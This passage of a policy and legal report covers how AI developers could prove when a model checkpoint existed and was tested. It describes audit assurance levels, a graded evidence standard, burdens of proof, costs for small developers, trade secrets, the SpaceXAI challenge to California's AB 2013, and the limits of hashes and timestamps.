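They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-2 would be a big improvement for questions of identity, because auditors would develop statistical "signatures" of a model's behaviour and check that the audited and deployed models match. The auditors would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which could reveal that it had reported only favourable results.

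Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire if any of them stopped being true. If the developer in the running case relaxed a filter in October, it could no longer cite an August audit that assumed the old filter. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do.

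The summary of the methods for AAL-1 and AAL-2 doesn't include hashes or timestamps. Adding both would take almost no effort and would let a later investigator check which checkpoint the auditors had.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that would require outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, regularly review each covered developer and its models, and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The draft is early and competes with other proposals. In *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors expect many governments to want confidence that a company has tested a model properly before they allow its deployment. They write that California will need to strengthen its own evaluation system.

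### A graded standard of proof

No regulator has adopted a single standard for dating AI models. The five levels below combine the audit and record-keeping rules, patent cases and technical methods from earlier sections. Each level includes the evidence from the levels above it in the table because, for example, repeating a calculation doesn't show when anyone first did it.

| Level | Evidence | Suitable claims |
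| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Signed statement | A named officer states the fact and its date | Routine notices, and the first report of an incident |
| 2. Contemporaneous record | A register, compute estimate, test log or incident report from the time, with its edit history | When the company knew something, and how it estimated its compute |
| 3. Independent timestamp | An outside party's date on a hash of the record or checkpoint | That a particular file existed by a certain day |
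| 4. Timestamp, proof of possession and the evaluator's own record | A storage challenge at the time, and an outside tester's dated notes and saved answers | That a company held a model, or had it tested before release |
| 5. Recomputation | An expert repeats parts of the training, conversion or tests | Who trained a model, how much compute it took, and whether a released copy came from the tested checkpoint |

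A higher level isn't always better. An incident report should need only a signature at first, and the timestamps and logs can follow, because a company that has to assemble them before reporting will report later.

A developer should have to meet a higher level if it gains a lot from the claim and could easily fake weaker evidence. "We tested this model before release" meets both conditions, because customers and regulators may trust the model on that basis, and the company controls the weights, the test access and the announcement. Level 4 is demanding mainly because someone outside the company has to be involved while the tests are happening.

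Regulators should announce the required level in advance, because a developer can't get a July timestamp in October.

### Who has to prove what

The duty to produce records is easy to confuse with the duty to persuade the court or regulator of the disputed fact, but the two may fall on different parties. Because the developer has most of the records, it should have to produce them even when the regulator makes the accusation.

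A developer that benefits from a date, for example by claiming credit for being first or an exemption for older models, should have to prove that date. But a regulator should have to prove that a developer's statement was false before fining the developer for it. Otherwise, a developer could be fined for lying just because its records are disorganized.

The level of evidence affects how much work the opponent has to do. At levels 1 and 2, a good reason for doubt, such as a register that nobody outside the team could see, should be enough to require more evidence from the developer. At level 3, anyone who disputes the date should have to show that it is wrong, as EU law already requires for qualified timestamps. At level 4, the developer has to connect the timestamp, the file and the tests, and the opponent can challenge each connection.

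Recomputation takes a lot of compute and exposes secrets, so an accuser should need some evidence before demanding it. A rival that says the developer stole its model could first run one of the ancestry tests on the two sets of weights. If the result shows a common origin, each company should have to open its training records to a neutral expert.

| Problem with the record | Reasonable consequence |
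| --- | --- |
| The developer made it late and says so | It counts as a record from the day it was made, and can support other evidence about earlier events |
| The developer lost it through ordinary deletion, and no rule required it | The developer may rely on outsiders' records instead |
| A rule required it, but it is missing | The developer has broken the record-keeping rule, and any claim of its own that depends on the record is unproven |
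| The developer deleted it to keep it out of a dispute | The court or regulator may presume that it was unfavourable |
| Someone at the company backdated it | Other records under that person's control count only if an outsider's record confirms them |

If an evaluation record is missing, the regulator can also have somebody test the released model now. This can't show that the developer tested it before September 2025, but it does show whether the model is dangerous, which is more urgent.

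### The cost for small developers

Small developers could reasonably object that outside evaluation costs them proportionally far more than it costs large ones. Training the model in the running case took about 5.7 million chip-hours, or about $11 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, so an AAL-1 audit would add roughly 3 to 5%. At the same price, a start-up that fine-tunes a public model on eight chips for a week would spend about $2,700 on computing, and the audit would cost more than 100 times as much.

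Both companies can afford the first three levels. An officer's signature and a dated register take some staff time, and hashing and timestamping the checkpoint takes a few minutes. Outside testing at level 4 is expensive, but a law can require it only from larger companies. For instance, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

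Such a threshold could let a small company release a dangerous model without outside tests, but a government institute could test the few small-company models that cause concern. Small developers that want to advertise outside tests should still have to prove them, but can avoid the expense by not making the claim.

### Trade secrets

A developer can meet the first three levels without revealing anything about the weights. Others could still infer from a public timestamp that a release is near, but the developer can avoid this by using a private timestamp authority or by timestamping one root hash each day that covers everything it saves.

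Level 4 requires more trust, since the evaluator uses an unreleased model. Companies already accept similar risks with financial auditors and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or monitored devices, and that only a few members of the team see sensitive documents. They also describe protected computing environments in which the company can't watch the tests and the auditors can't copy the model. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

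The objection is strongest against recomputation, because the expert needs the training data and the method, which may be the most valuable things the company owns. A court should therefore order recomputation only when the dispute is about the training itself, and only for a random sample of the run. Some risk of a leak will remain, and a developer that considers that risk too great can give up its claim to have trained the model first.

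### Compelled speech and the suit over AB 2013

A company can also argue that a disclosure rule violates the US First Amendment by forcing it to speak. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is making this argument against California's AB 2013, which requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover.

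Two of the topics are the period when the data were collected and the date the developer first used each dataset. These could help in a dispute like the running case. If the developer stated in its summary that it first used a dataset in August 2025, it would have difficulty claiming that a model trained on that dataset was finished on 30 July.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, and asked the court to block the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March 2026. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. He also rejected, at that stage, the company's claim that the disclosures would destroy its trade secrets, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret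 Defense*.

SpaceXAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the judges review the law. The company wants *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive. Bernal applied an intermediate test, under which the state needs a valid interest in the information. California prefers the most lenient test, *rational basis*. A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could also threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

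The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Another Ninth Circuit decision, from 9 November, may indicate which rules about dates would survive. The court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the rules on emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and on their climate-related financial risks (Mayer Brown, *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling*, 2026).

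By analogy, a rule requiring a developer to report a checkpoint's hash, save date and evaluator's name looks fairly safe because these are facts about the developer's own work, while a rule requiring it to predict how dangerous the model could be looks more vulnerable. The analogy is imperfect because the court also relied on the importance of emissions to investors. A legislature worried about a legal challenge could require developers to keep the records and show them to a regulator on request, rather than publish them. That would weaken the argument about public speech, though a company could still sue.

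### False confidence in hashes

A regulator that receives a hash and a valid timestamp may stop asking questions, although neither shows that the file is a working model or that anyone tested it. Dishonest developers would then have an easy way to look reliable. Financial auditing has a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap." The public thinks an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

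Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring developers to state what each hash is supposed to prove. A timestamp is enough to support "this hash existed on 30 July". To support "this is the model that the evaluators tested", the developer needs the evaluators' own record of the hash and the saved answers. If the developer can't state a claim and support it, the regulator should disregard the hash when making its decision. Regulators should also pick some developers at random each year and have an expert run the hashed weights, because otherwise nobody would discover that a developer had hashed a file of random numbers instead of a model.

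This won't help with a developer that timestamps, tests and releases one model honestly while using a more dangerous one inside the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company as a whole. To find the other model, auditors have to look at the company's chips and talk to its staff.

### The evidence file for 30 July

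If the developer in the running case had prepared from the start, its file would contain the following records.

| Record | Who else could confirm it | What it supports | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer's statement about 30 July | Nobody | Defines the claim | 1 |
| Compute estimate of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from before the run | The recipients of the EU notice | What the developer knew, and when | 2 |
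| Delivery notes with 10,000 serial numbers | Server maker, carrier | The chips arrived before 6 July | 2 |
| Job log and electricity readings | Electricity supplier, chip manufacturer | The chips were running in July | 2 |
| Checkpoint register, with the hash and a monthly signature from another team | The other team | The developer recorded the checkpoint on 30 July | 2 |
| Timestamp on the signed hash | Timestamp authority | The checkpoint existed by 30 July | 3 |
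| Answer to an inspector's challenge on a disconnected machine | The inspector | The developer held the file that day | 4 |
| Evaluator's notes and saved answers from August | The evaluator | The tests took place before the release | 4 |
| Hourly timestamps on the training checkpoints, with a seed from a public value on 6 July | Timestamp authority, and an expert who repeats some segments | The training took place in July | 5 |
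| Record of the compression to 35 gigabytes | An expert who repeats it | The released model came from the tested checkpoint | 5 |

An examiner should check whether the records agree before studying any of them closely. The job log should begin around 6 July and cover just under 24 days. There should be about 570 hourly timestamps, apart from gaps when machines failed. The computing equipment should have used about 8 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. A forger can fake any one of these figures, but faking them all would also require altering records at the electricity supplier and the timestamp authority.

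The file should also contain records that don't help the developer, such as failed tests, abandoned runs and the evaluator's criticisms. An index should give the date of each addition, as in an audit file.

A developer that did none of the cryptographic work in July 2025 could still have useful evidence. Its cloud provider's records might show a 140-gigabyte upload to its account on 30 July, with a checksum (a short value computed from the file) that matches the final checkpoint. If the checksum is a secure hash, this record is nearly as good as a timestamp and is also evidence that the developer controlled the file. An outside service's copy of the July training errors would also help if an old checkpoint survives to check them against. The delivery notes and meter readings would be the same as if the developer had done the cryptographic work.

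The August evaluation would be harder to reconstruct. If the evaluator saved its prompts and the model's answers, an expert could rerun the prompts and compare the answers. If it kept only a summary with the model's name, the developer could prove that somebody tested a model in August, but not that it was this one. In that case, the developer should say that an outside evaluator tested "a version of the model" and have the released version tested again.

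Neither file supports a claim that the developer held nothing else on 30 July. The officer should leave that claim out of the signed statement, or limit it to the chips and accounts the developer has listed.
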